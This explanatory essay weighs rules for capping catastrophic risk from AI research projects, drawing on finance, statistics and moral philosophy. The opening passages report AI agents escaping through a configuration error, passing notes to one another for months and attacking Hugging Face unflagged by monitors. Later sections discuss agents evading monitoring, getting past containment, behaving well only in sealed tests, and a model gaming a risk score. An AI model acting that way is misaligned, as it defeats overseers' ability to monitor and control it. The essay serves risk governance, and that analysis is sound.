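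In September another internal model got limited internet access through a configuration error. The security upgrades OpenAI had made after the first incident were insufficient, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. The company stopped training again and said it expected to pause again in future (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). This pause lasted less than a week. Training resumed on October 1 with more safeguards and no internet access, and three weeks later the safety groups METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, 2026).

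These pauses support the prediction that limits tighten after a shock, but not the prediction that they tighten too much. The first response was too weak to prevent a second escape, and the second response left vulnerabilities for outsiders to find. The federal government was even further from overreacting. Condon reports that President Trump, who thinks fears about AI are overblown, said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

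American policy on gain-of-function research, which went from a pause to renewed funding to a ban, may be a better example of the full cycle. The 2014 pause followed safety lapses at federal laboratories. But changes of administration and the argument over the origin of Covid-19 also affected the later decisions, so this isn't clean evidence either.

### When calm is good evidence

A board should lower its estimate of a danger when it gets good evidence that the danger is smaller. Even the fall in value at risk (VaR) in calm markets is partly justified, because one quiet day is usually followed by another. A bank makes a mistake when it uses that short-term forecast to justify positions it can't sell quickly when conditions change. A board reviewing AI research would make the same kind of mistake if it used one model's record to approve a different model.

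Suppose Project C's agents run for a year without an incident. Their original 0.001 chance of catastrophe consisted of 0.0004 from agents escaping control, 0.0003 from theft and 0.0003 from misuse by staff. If the quiet year justified halving all three, the total would be 0.0005, and the board could approve another year with the same model. (How much an accident-free record can really prove is a separate statistical problem.)

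Now suppose the company wants the agents to use the much stronger model from Project B. The year's record still says something about its locks, its staff and its security team. It says little about whether the new model will try to escape, or could. If the board kept the lower figures for theft and misuse but restored the original figure for escape, the total would be

0.00015 + 0.00015 + 0.0004 = 0.0007,

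and the project would fail the cap. Even this may be too generous, since a stronger model is probably better at escaping and more attractive to thieves.

A calm period is also uninformative if the company would have missed the warning signs. According to Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, OpenAI's agents had passed notes to one another for months before the attack on Hugging Face, and the company's monitoring failed to flag what they were doing during the attack. A board that counted those months as accident-free would have mistaken poor monitoring for good behavior. A sharp rise in the estimate after an incident may therefore be a correction rather than an overreaction.

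The board could therefore adapt stressed calibration by basing its first risk estimate for each new model on the worst record of any comparable system, and lowering the estimate only as evidence about that model came in. The countercyclical buffer applies only in part. The board could require companies to build up monitoring and containment during quiet periods. But bank regulators relax the buffer after a shock to keep credit flowing, and the board would have no such reason to relax its requirements after an incident.

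Another advantage of the Spanish formula was that officials didn't have to find the courage to tighten the rule each year during a boom. A research board could similarly decide, before it needs a pause, what conditions would end one. In September OpenAI said it would resume training when confident in its additional safeguards. The pause lasted six days, and it might well have lasted longer if the condition had been that outside testers could find no serious way out of the company's test environments.

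## Estimating the probability of a rare dangerous step

A year without a catastrophe is very weak evidence that Project C's annual risk is as low as 0.001. Even if the risk were 50 percent a year, half of all such projects would get through their first year safely.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose each of n independent trials has the same probability p of an accident. The chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

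(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

A board would need about 6,000 clean trials to be this confident that a project was under the cap of 0.0005. Confirming Project A's figure of 0.000001 would take 3 million. A single accident would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, so the board would need about 9,500 trials instead of 6,000 to show that the project was under the cap.

For Project C, one trial is a year of running the agents, and one clean year gives an upper bound of 95 percent on the probability of a dangerous step in a year. (The 3/n shortcut works only when n is large.) Counting the year as 12 monthly trials doesn't lower the bound, because 12 clean months give a bound of about 22 percent a month, which compounds to the same 95 percent over a year.

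Assessors who already have a view of the risk learn just as little from a clean year. Suppose they think Project C's annual risk is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.01, which gives an average of 0.0055. After a clean year, the average falls to 0.00548. To halve their estimate, they would need other evidence, such as a record of escape attempts that the containment had stopped.

An upper bound is also easy to misread. One group that studied the Brookhaven collider put the chance of catastrophe below 2 in 100 million over ten years, and concluded that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. Kent points out that this is wrong. Five hundred million years is 50 million ten-year periods, and 50 million × 0.00000002 = 1, so the bound would allow about a 63 percent chance of destroying the Earth at some point.

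Project B offers no trials, because the company trains the new model only once and has already taken the risk by the end of that run. Earlier training runs don't count as trials because they produced weaker models, which posed a different danger. In Project C, a company could run 6,000 agents in a week, but copies of one model share its flaws, so 6,000 clean runs would not be 6,000 independent trials. If the agents would misbehave only when they had a real chance of escaping, every run in a sealed test environment would be clean. A safety record is also biased when the failure is extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

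### Sampling errors in finance

Banks have far more data than an AI board ever will, and their estimates of tail risk are still poor. In *Why risk is so hard to measure*, Danielsson and Zhou (2015) simulated losses from fat-tailed distributions ten million times, estimated the 99 percent value at risk (VaR) and the 97.5 percent expected shortfall (ES) from each sample, and compared the estimates with the true values. The table gives the range that contained 99 percent of the estimates, as multiples of the true value, when the chance of a loss greater than x falls in proportion to 1/x³ for large x.

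| Daily data | 99% VaR | 97.5% ES |
|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 0.65 to 2.16 | 0.60 to 2.14 |
| 2 years | 0.70 to 1.73 | 0.66 to 1.82 |
| 10 years | 0.84 to 1.23 | 0.82 to 1.31 |
| 50 years | 0.92 to 1.09 | 0.91 to 1.12 |

With 300 days of data, a bank could easily estimate its risk at two-thirds or twice the true figure, even under the best possible conditions, where every simulated loss comes from one unchanging distribution. Danielsson and Zhou found that the estimates behaved as statistical theory predicts only with about half a century of daily data, and few banks hold anything that has stayed the same for that long.

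Yamai and Yoshiba (2005), in *Value-at-risk versus expected shortfall*, showed that expected shortfall (ES) needs a larger sample than value-at-risk (VaR) to be equally accurate. The lower confidence level in the Basel rules makes ES more accurate, but in large samples it is still less accurate than VaR if the chance of a loss greater than x falls more slowly than 1/x⁶. In the American stocks that Danielsson and Zhou examined for the 2017 version of their paper, the exponent averaged 3.3 and was below 6 for every stock.

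When a bank has too few extreme losses to estimate a high VaR directly, the 2017 version suggests estimating a less extreme figure, such as the 90 percent VaR, and scaling it up. If the chance of exceeding x is proportional to 1/xᵃ, the 99 percent VaR is 10^(1/a) times the 90 percent VaR, or 2.15 times when a is 3. The further the bank extrapolates, the more the answer depends on a. To get from 90 percent to the 99.95 percent level that would suit a research board, the bank would multiply by 3.8 if a is 4, but by 8.3 if a is 2.5.

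### Extrapolating from test prompts to rare behavior

AI developers can similarly extrapolate from a model's behavior in testing to its behavior with far more users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this for several of Anthropic's Claude models. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small chance of answering it, and the researchers measured that chance for each test prompt. They found that the highest of these chances rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows.

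Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The worst 1 percent each have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing harmful instructions, and the worst 0.1 percent have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it will shrink by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is then 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2 percent, for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7 percent, for the worst in 100,000. In practice, the researchers fitted a line to the ten most dangerous prompts in each test.

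They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the share was 72 percent. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so the forecasts outside that range must have been far off. About a third of all forecasts were too low, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

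This is an achievement because a developer can get a warning about harmful answers that never appeared in testing. But the largest deployment in the experiments was only about a thousand times the size of the test. The test prompts also came from the same source as the deployment prompts, while real users invent new kinds of requests.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, took real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. One possible reason is that the test set lacked a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in a hundred million can get a model to comply with a harmful request, a test with a million prompts will probably include none of them, while a deployment with ten billion will include about a hundred. When a model's responses to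 common prompts are little guide to its responses to the rare kind, no method of extrapolation can correct the forecast.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore tried changing the model instead of the method, training it so that the forecast from a small test would match the worst results in a larger one. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has. They warn that a model might learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply.

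A board could use such forecasts for Project C if the company had already trained the model that runs the agents. It can't use them for Project B, because the model to be tested doesn't exist when the board has to decide. The forecasts also cover only the probability of a behavior, such as giving harmful instructions, so the board would still have to estimate how likely that behavior is to cause a catastrophe.

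### Chains of conditional probabilities

Engineers often estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster by breaking it into steps. For Project C, assessors might estimate a 0.1 chance for each of four steps, given that the earlier ones have happened: an agent tries to escape, it evades the monitoring, it gets past the containment, and its escape leads to a catastrophe. The product is 0.0001, well below the cap of 0.0005.

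The probability of each later step has to be conditional on the earlier steps. An agent that can evade the monitoring is probably also good at getting past the containment. If its chance of getting past the containment is 0.6, the product rises to 0.0006 and the project fails. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, report that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to leave out such dependencies.

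Small errors also build up along a chain. If the estimate for each of the four steps is typically off by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of nine. If all four estimates are too low by a factor of three, the product is too low by a factor of 81. A chain covers only one path to disaster, so the board also has to add up the probabilities for every path anyone has thought of.

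Estimating each step separately is still better than guessing the total, because reviewers can test some of the estimates. An outside team can attack the monitoring and containment to find out whether 0.1 is plausible. But the estimate for the last step, from escape to catastrophe, usually rests on opinion alone.

### Expert judgment

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Like people assessing AI risk, those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on. The essay argues that decision-makers have to use rough expert probabilities whenever they can't avoid a choice. A research board can't avoid one, since refusing a project is also a choice.

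One recent survey of such opinions used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after learning what the others think. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. They put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24, assuming governments and companies did nothing new to prevent one. Assuming cost-effective precautions, they still put the chance above 5 percent for all 24.

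These figures are alarming, but the study defined catastrophe broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or harm to society as serious as the collapse of democratic norms. A 10 percent chance of $100 billion in damage and a 10 percent chance of a million deaths need very different limits. The experts also judged whole categories of risk, while a board has to judge single projects. If 200 projects contributed equally to a 10 percent risk, each would be at the cap of 0.0005, but the survey gives no way to divide the total among them.

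Experts also disagree with people who are good at forecasting. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports the results of the tournament that Clancy used. The median specialist put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The specialists know more about AI but may have chosen the field because they were already worried, while the superforecasters earned their records on near-term questions. Nobody can check in time which group is right, so a board's choice of which group to trust largely determines whether it approves the research.

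A more basic problem is that experts can't assign a probability to a disaster they haven't imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating imagination from estimation. One team would write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes, and insurance underwriters would then estimate the likelihood and cost of each. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process regularly. The researchers use a mathematical model to support keeping the writers independent of the underwriters, and they expect the process to reduce excessive pessimism, because a disaster may look less likely once someone has to spell out every step.

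American terrorism insurance offers a precedent. The US government requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. In one exercise, a car bomb spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday, with a light wind from the southwest. In August, *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) called on the government to run the same kind of exercise for the most severe AI risks.

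The Atlanta exercise supports only half of the proposal. Insurers were told exactly what had happened in an attack and asked what it would cost them, but not how likely such an attack was. Underwriters could therefore help a board that uses expected shortfall (ES), which requires estimating the size of the worst losses, more than one that uses a probability cap.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

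A very low estimate usually comes from an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

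Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The overall risk is then about a thousand times what the report calculated, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

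Scientific arguments probably fail at least one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the bomb's designers had left a reaction involving one form of lithium out of their calculations.

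The collider studies had the same weakness. One of them took about 30 steps to reach its bound of 2 in a billion per year. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the bound. The collider had been running for five years before Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark noticed a gap in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because observers can exist only where their planet has survived. They repaired the argument and still found a very low risk. A physicist later spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that CERN's newer collider would create a dangerous black hole, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but no human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that low.

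This changes the results most for the safest of the invented projects. Suppose every safety argument has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. That adds about 0.0001 to each project's probability of catastrophe.

| Project | Stated risk | Risk allowing for flaws | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: interpretability tool | 0.000001 | 0.000101 | 1,000 | 9.9 |
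| B: new training method | 0.01 | 0.01 | 20 | 20 |
| C: automated research agents | 0.001 | 0.00109 | 20 | 18 |
| D: study of a dangerous capability | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 5 | 2.5 |

Project A now narrowly fails the ratio threshold of 10, though it still passes the probability cap of 0.0005. Project B, which is far more dangerous, is unaffected. The board might reasonably object that a mistake about an interpretability tool is less likely to be catastrophic than a mistake about research agents, and use a smaller number for Project A. But it would need a reason for that number beyond the argument it was checking.

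A common objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that dropping the pencil has no plausible way of causing a disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two risks cancel out. This reply is sound for the pencil but doesn't apply to Project B, because people can describe how the project might go wrong.

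A second, independent safety argument can bring the risk back down. If Project A had two unrelated arguments, each with a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in 10,000. The added risk would fall from 0.0001 to 0.000001, and the project's ratio would rise back to about 500. A board should therefore give more credit for a second, independent argument than for extra decimal places in the first. Two arguments that both rely on the same test of the model's honesty would count as one.

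### How estimation errors affect each rule

To compare the rules, suppose that estimates of risk are log-normally distributed around the true risk, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. About 68 percent of estimates are then within a factor of ten of the true risk, which is close to the 72 percent that Jones and colleagues achieved. The assumed error is also close to the error in the four-step chain, but it is probably too small for catastrophes that nobody has seen.

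Under the ratio rule, the estimated risk is in the denominator, so a risk estimate that is ten times too low makes the ratio ten times too high. On average, the estimated ratio is

exp[(ln 10)²/2] = exp(2.65) ≈ 14

times the true one. A few huge underestimates account for most of this, and half of the estimated ratios are still too low. If the estimates of benefit have independent errors of the same size, the average rises to about 200 times the true ratio.

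When a board decides whether to approve a project, the chance of passing matters more than the average. The next table gives that chance for each invented project if its stated risk is the true risk, the board's estimate of that risk has an error of the assumed size, and the benefits are known exactly.

| Project | Chance of passing the ratio rule | Chance of passing the probability cap |
|---|---|---|
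| A: interpretability tool | 98% | 99.7% |
| B: new training method | 62% | 10% |
| C: automated research agents | 62% | 38% |
| D: study of a dangerous capability | 38% | 76% |

A project whose true risk is four times the cap passes if the estimate is too low by at least a factor of four, which happens about 27 percent of the time. If only the risk estimate is uncertain, a project whose true benefit-to-risk ratio is a quarter of the threshold passes just as often, so the two rules do equally well on projects that miss the limit by the same factor. The ratio rule does worse when the benefit is uncertain too. With errors of a factor of ten in both estimates, the same project passes 34 percent of the time.

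The damage is much greater when a board ranks projects and picks the best. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains why. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the option that looks best is likely to be one whose value was overestimated. Suppose ten projects all have a true ratio of 5, and the board approves the one with the highest estimated ratio. The estimate of its danger will typically be too low by a factor of about 30, so its ratio will appear to be more than 150. With 100 such projects, the factor rises to about 290.

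A probability cap has a milder form of the same problem. The dangerous projects that pass are the ones whose risk someone underestimated, but a larger underestimate gives a project no advantage once it is under the cap. The cap becomes unreliable if applicants can try again. If a project whose true risk is four times the cap needs approval from just one of five independent assessors, it passes about 80 percent of the time. If the board averages the logarithms of the five estimates, the project passes about 9 percent of the time. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the assessors share, such as missing the same threat.

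Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate toward the typical value for similar projects. Suppose research agents typically carry a risk of 0.001, individual projects vary around that by a factor of ten, and estimates are also off by a factor of ten. The best guess is halfway between the estimate and the typical value on a logarithmic scale. If an applicant reported a risk of 0.00001, the board would score it as 0.0001. This works well when the board knows the typical value, but for AI catastrophes it would have to guess.

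### Upper confidence bounds

A board could also allow for error by adding a safety margin. Suppose assessors think Project D's risk is around 0.0001, give or take a factor of ten. The possible values average about 0.0014, because the high values raise the average much more than the low ones reduce it. That average is the probability of a catastrophe given what the assessors know, and it is nearly three times the cap. A board that compares the assessors' middle estimate with the cap would therefore accept more risk than it intends.

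A stricter board would require 95 percent confidence that the true risk is below the cap. *Controlling Tail Risk Measures with Estimation Error* recommends a similar correction for value at risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES), using a confidence interval instead of a single estimate. If the estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten, the upper bound is 10^1.645, or about 44, times the estimate. A project would then need an estimated risk below about 0.000011 to meet the cap of 0.0005.

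This makes dangerous mistakes rare. A project whose true risk is four times the cap would pass about 1 percent of the time instead of 27 percent. But it also stops many safe projects. One whose true risk is a tenth of the cap would fail about three times out of four. If the board used the same upper bound in the ratio rule, every ratio would fall by a factor of 44, to about 23 for Project A and less than 1 for the other three. With this much uncertainty, both rules would approve only Project A.

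If the board required accident records, it would forbid even more projects. Any project with fewer than 6,000 accident-free trials would have an upper bound above the cap, so no new training or containment method could pass. Project D would also fail, although its findings might make later models safer.

The margin gives applicants a reason to gather better evidence. If Project D's team could reduce the uncertainty from a factor of ten to a factor of two, the upper bound would fall from 44 times the estimate to about 3 times. The project would then pass, with a bound of 0.0003, even though the estimate had not changed. An applicant could get the same result by claiming to be more certain, so the assessors would have to set the margin. They could base it on how much independent teams' estimates differed when they assessed the same project without seeing one another's answers. This would still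 understate the uncertainty if all the teams had been trained in the same methods.

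## Adding up the risks of many projects and laboratories

A rule that judges each project separately does not limit the total risk, even if the estimates are perfect. The company behind Project C could divide its research agents into ten groups and apply for each one separately. Each application would carry a 0.0001 chance of catastrophe and pass the cap of 0.0005, but the ten groups together would be as dangerous as the project the board refused. An ES cap on each project has the same weakness.

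Splitting doesn't help under the ratio rule, since each group would have a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the expected loss, so the ratio would still be 20. But applicants could gain by merging projects. Although Project D fails by itself, it would pass if merged with Project C, because the combined project has a benefit of 205 and an expected loss of 11, which gives a ratio of 18.6.

The ratio rule doesn't limit total risk either. A board that approves Projects A, B and C accepts a combined risk of catastrophe of about 1.1 percent if the projects are independent. If it approved a similar batch every year for 20 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 20 percent.

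### A monthly cap over a whole transition

Risk adds up in the same way under the AI Futures Project's example cap of 1 percent per company per month. A company that stays exactly at the cap for 18 months runs a 16.5 percent risk of catastrophe over that period (1 − 0.99¹⁸).

| Companies at the cap | Risk over 18 months | Risk over 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% | 26% |
| 3 | 42% | 60% |
| 5 | 60% | 78% |

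The figure of 42 percent is expected, because the group started from a total of about 40 percent for three companies. But the cap produces that total only if there are three companies and the transition lasts 18 months. Either two more companies or an extra year at the cap would raise the total to 60 percent. AI Futures Project also treats 1 percent as an average. It expects the later months to be more dangerous, so it would set the maximum for any one month above 1 percent.

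The rows for three and five companies assume that the companies fail independently. But the companies use similar training methods, so their models may share flaws. If five companies always failed together, the chance of a catastrophe in a given month would be 1 percent instead of 4.9 percent, and the risk over 18 months would be 16.5 percent instead of 60 percent. The 18-month risk would be only slightly above 60 percent if no two companies ever failed in the same month. A regulator who adds up the companies' risks will therefore never understate the chance of at least one catastrophe, provided each estimate is right.

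Correlation between failures is more dangerous when the world could survive one catastrophe but not several at once. If each failure causes a loss of 10,000 units, the monthly 97.5 percent expected shortfall (ES) for five independent companies is about 10,400. If the companies always fail together, the ES is 20,000, although the expected loss is the same.

### Permissible risks that add up to a forbidden one

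A cap of 0.0005 on each project's chance of catastrophe allows two projects with a 0.0004 chance each, but rules out a single project with a 0.0008 chance. Philosophers have debated the same inconsistency in absolute moral rules, which forbid certain acts whatever good they would do. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Smith and Jackson (2006) asked how such a rule applies when nobody is sure whether an act is of the forbidden kind. In their example, a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Nobody knows whether the skier is doing it on purpose. Someone who believes it is always wrong to kill an innocent person has to decide how likely it must be that the skier is innocent before shooting is forbidden.

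Suppose the rule allows shooting a skier who threatens a group if there is less than a 5 percent chance that the skier is innocent. If two skiers threaten two different groups, and each has a 4 percent chance of being innocent, the rule allows each shot. But the chance of killing at least one innocent person by taking both shots is 1 − 0.96² = 7.8 percent, so the rule seems to forbid shooting both.

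The obvious alternatives to a threshold are worse. Huemer (2010) points out in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that a rule against any chance of wrongdoing would forbid almost every act, and a rule against only those acts that are certain to be wrong would almost never apply. Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that if a fixed limit on a single act permits some risk, enough permitted acts will add up to a forbidden one. This is true whether the limit applies to the probability of harm, the expected harm or its variance.

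One reply is to apply the threshold to everything a person does, so that the second shot becomes wrong once the first has used up most of the allowed risk. Huemer objects that this would make criminal justice impossible. Even if courts demanded a standard of proof a thousand times stricter than the threshold, they would almost certainly punish an innocent person over millions of trials. Each conviction would raise the standard of proof for the next defendant if the total included other people's acts, and if it included only each juror's own acts, the standard would depend on which trials the jurors had sat on before.

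These objections are weaker for AI research because a society can stop approving dangerous projects for the rest of the year, whereas it can't stop holding trials. One person's permission also often depends on what others have already done, as when a city stops issuing permits to draw water from a shrinking reservoir.

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi et al., 2008) defends the threshold by basing it on what each individual is entitled to object to. The two skiers are different people, and neither faces more than the permitted risk of being killed while innocent, so both shots are allowed. Huemer replies that this version has absurd results. With a threshold of 10 percent, it would forbid a soldier to shoot one person who has a 10.1 percent chance of being innocent, but allow the soldier to destroy one of ten cities at random, because each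 resident would face only a 10 percent risk.

For a global catastrophe, the individual version leads to a limit on the total risk from all projects. Huemer concedes that this version works poorly when several acts endanger the same person, but expects such cases to be less common. In AI research they are normal, because every project that could cause human extinction endangers the same eight billion people. Each of those people could reasonably object to the combined risk, however small the risk from each project.

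Huemer proposes giving up absolute rules and weighting each possible wrong by its probability, as the ratio rule does. This removes the inconsistency, because if two independent projects each have a ratio above 10, so does the pair. But it does not limit the total risk, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that such weighting may give implausible importance to tiny probabilities of enormous harm. Lee-Stronach instead defends absolute rules that compare an act with its alternatives, such as a rule against taking more risk of wrongdoing than necessary. A research board could adopt that rule too, but many necessary risks could still add up to a large one.

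### Dividing a risk budget

A risk budget limits the total risk of all approved projects together. If pᵢ is the probability that project i causes a catastrophe, the simplest budget requires

Σ pᵢ ≤ Q,

where Q is the most the board will accept in a year. With Q at 0.002, the board could approve Projects A, C and D, which total about 0.0011, but not B. Splitting Project C would achieve nothing, because its parts would use as much of the budget as the whole. The budget also has to cover a long enough period. A new allowance of 0.002 every year would permit a risk of about 10 percent over 50 years.

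The board then has to decide who may use the budget. Giving each of the four projects an equal share of 0.0005 would be the same as the original cap, and the board would refuse Project C even though A and D would leave about 95 percent of the budget unused. Giving each company an equal share would be more flexible, but a careless company would get as much as a careful one, and the rule could encourage companies to set up subsidiaries to get more shares.

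An auction would give the budget to the companies that value it most. The regulator could sell 20 permits, each allowing a 0.0001 chance of catastrophe. Project C would need ten. If its team halved the agents' risk, it could sell five, so every company would have a reason to reduce its risk. But companies would bid according to their expected profits, not the public benefit, and Project D might lose to a more lucrative product. The regulator could reserve some permits for safety research. An auction would also put a price on each 0.0001 of measured risk, which would increase the reward for gaming the estimates.

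The board could also charge each project for its contribution to the total ES. A project's contribution is the average loss it causes in the worst 2.5 percent of cases for all the projects combined, and the contributions always add up to the total. Of the four invented projects, Project B would bear about 90 percent of the charge.

This method is less fair when one project makes another more dangerous. If Project C's agents switched to Project B's stronger model and their chance of catastrophe rose from 0.001 to 0.004, the joint ES of B and C would rise from 4,400 to 5,600. The method would assign the extra 1,200 to Project C because its agents would cause the losses, even though Project B supplied the model. If the board instead assigned each project the ES it added to that of the projects already approved, the shares would depend on which project applied first. Averaging over both orders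 would split the extra 1,200 equally, assigning 4,600 to B and 1,000 to C.

Banerjee and Raju have the same difficulty dividing a budget among the data, hardware and models of a single AI system. They add up the three risks but warn that the parts are not independent and that it may not be possible to tell from the system's behavior how much each contributes.

When the catastrophe is extinction, the 97.5 percent ES also stops rising once the total probability reaches 2.5 percent. A regulator who based the budget on it could not tell a 3 percent risk from a 60 percent one, so it would be better to state the budget as a probability.

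The main practical objection to a shared budget is that it rewards whoever uses it first. If two companies started projects like C in January, they would use up the year's 0.002, and the board would have to refuse Project D in June however useful its findings might be. Companies would rush to apply with half-prepared projects. Fishing regulators ran into this problem when they limited the total catch but not each boat's share. By the early 1990s, Alaska's halibut boats raced to land the year's catch in a few days, often in dangerous weather, until regulators introduced individual quotas in 1995. A research board could similarly give each company its own share, or release part of the budget each quarter and compare all of that quarter's applications. Individual shares would stop the rush but favor established companies over new ones.

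### Risk ceilings and deadlines

A limit on risk may also require more delay than a government will accept. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modeled whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a deadline for development. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, follows an AI laboratory from the first model that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts. The laboratory divides a growing supply of computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Its hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet, is

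λ = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S),

where F is the model's capability, v is the speed at which capability is rising, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the state risk of having such a model, and k(F) × v is the step risk of building a stronger one. Adding 0.69 to S halves both. If H is the hazard added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

In Gan's main scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The regulator allows at most 12 months of delay, about the time a rival would need to catch up. It also caps the combined risk from three companies at 4.92 percent a month, or about 1.6 percent each.

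The regulator can meet both the ceiling and the deadline only if safety research is productive enough, and nobody knows how productive it is. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state risk alone would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve that risk 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan assumes, a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 of the 30 months it has. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both.

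Gan then looks for a policy that does meet them. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then carries out the development it would have done at full speed. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the laboratory can use the rest for safety or for customers.

| Policy | Lowest productivity that meets both limits, relative to Gan's assumption | Chance of catastrophe | Value of services lost over five years |
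|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Exceeds the ceiling | 75% | None |
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare computing power for safety | 0.69 | 8% at a productivity of 0.69; 2% at 1 | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of computing power for safety | 1 | 8% at 1 | 4.1% |

The 13 percent loss understates how hard the strictest policy would be on customers, who would get no service for the first 30 months. Better evidence that safety research works would greatly reduce the loss from keeping the promise, as the last row shows. Gan leaves open whether any policy would succeed at productivities between 0.57 and 0.69. The strategy also relies on early safety knowledge continuing to protect later models. If half of that knowledge became useless as models improved, the laboratory would need safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes.

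Slowing down can even increase the risk. If safety research achieved nothing, requiring a laboratory to reserve minimum shares of its computing power for customers and safety would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory would spend longer with dangerous models.

The contrast between 8 and 75 percent rests on assumed figures, so it is not evidence about real AI development. The 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the year of allowable delay are the AI Futures Project's judgments, offered as an example. Gan also used them to derive the productivity of safety research, assuming that a one-year pause during which computing power did not grow would result in the group's figure of 40 percent risk under regulation. The scenario also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts. Gan's more general result is that the same ceiling can take a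 few months or many years to meet, depending on a quantity that nobody has measured.

The model also shows that a monthly ceiling guarantees little. A hazard of 4.92 percent a month for 30 months would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan's policies give a much lower chance only because they keep the hazard far below the ceiling most of the time. Gan notes that a budget for the cumulative hazard, H, would limit the probability of catastrophe directly. To keep that probability below 10 percent, for example, the regulator would require H to stay below −ln(0.9) = 0.105.

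### Several laboratories sharing one hazard

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) adds competition to the model. Three laboratories race for commercial leadership, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Each laboratory's research contributes a third of the total hazard.

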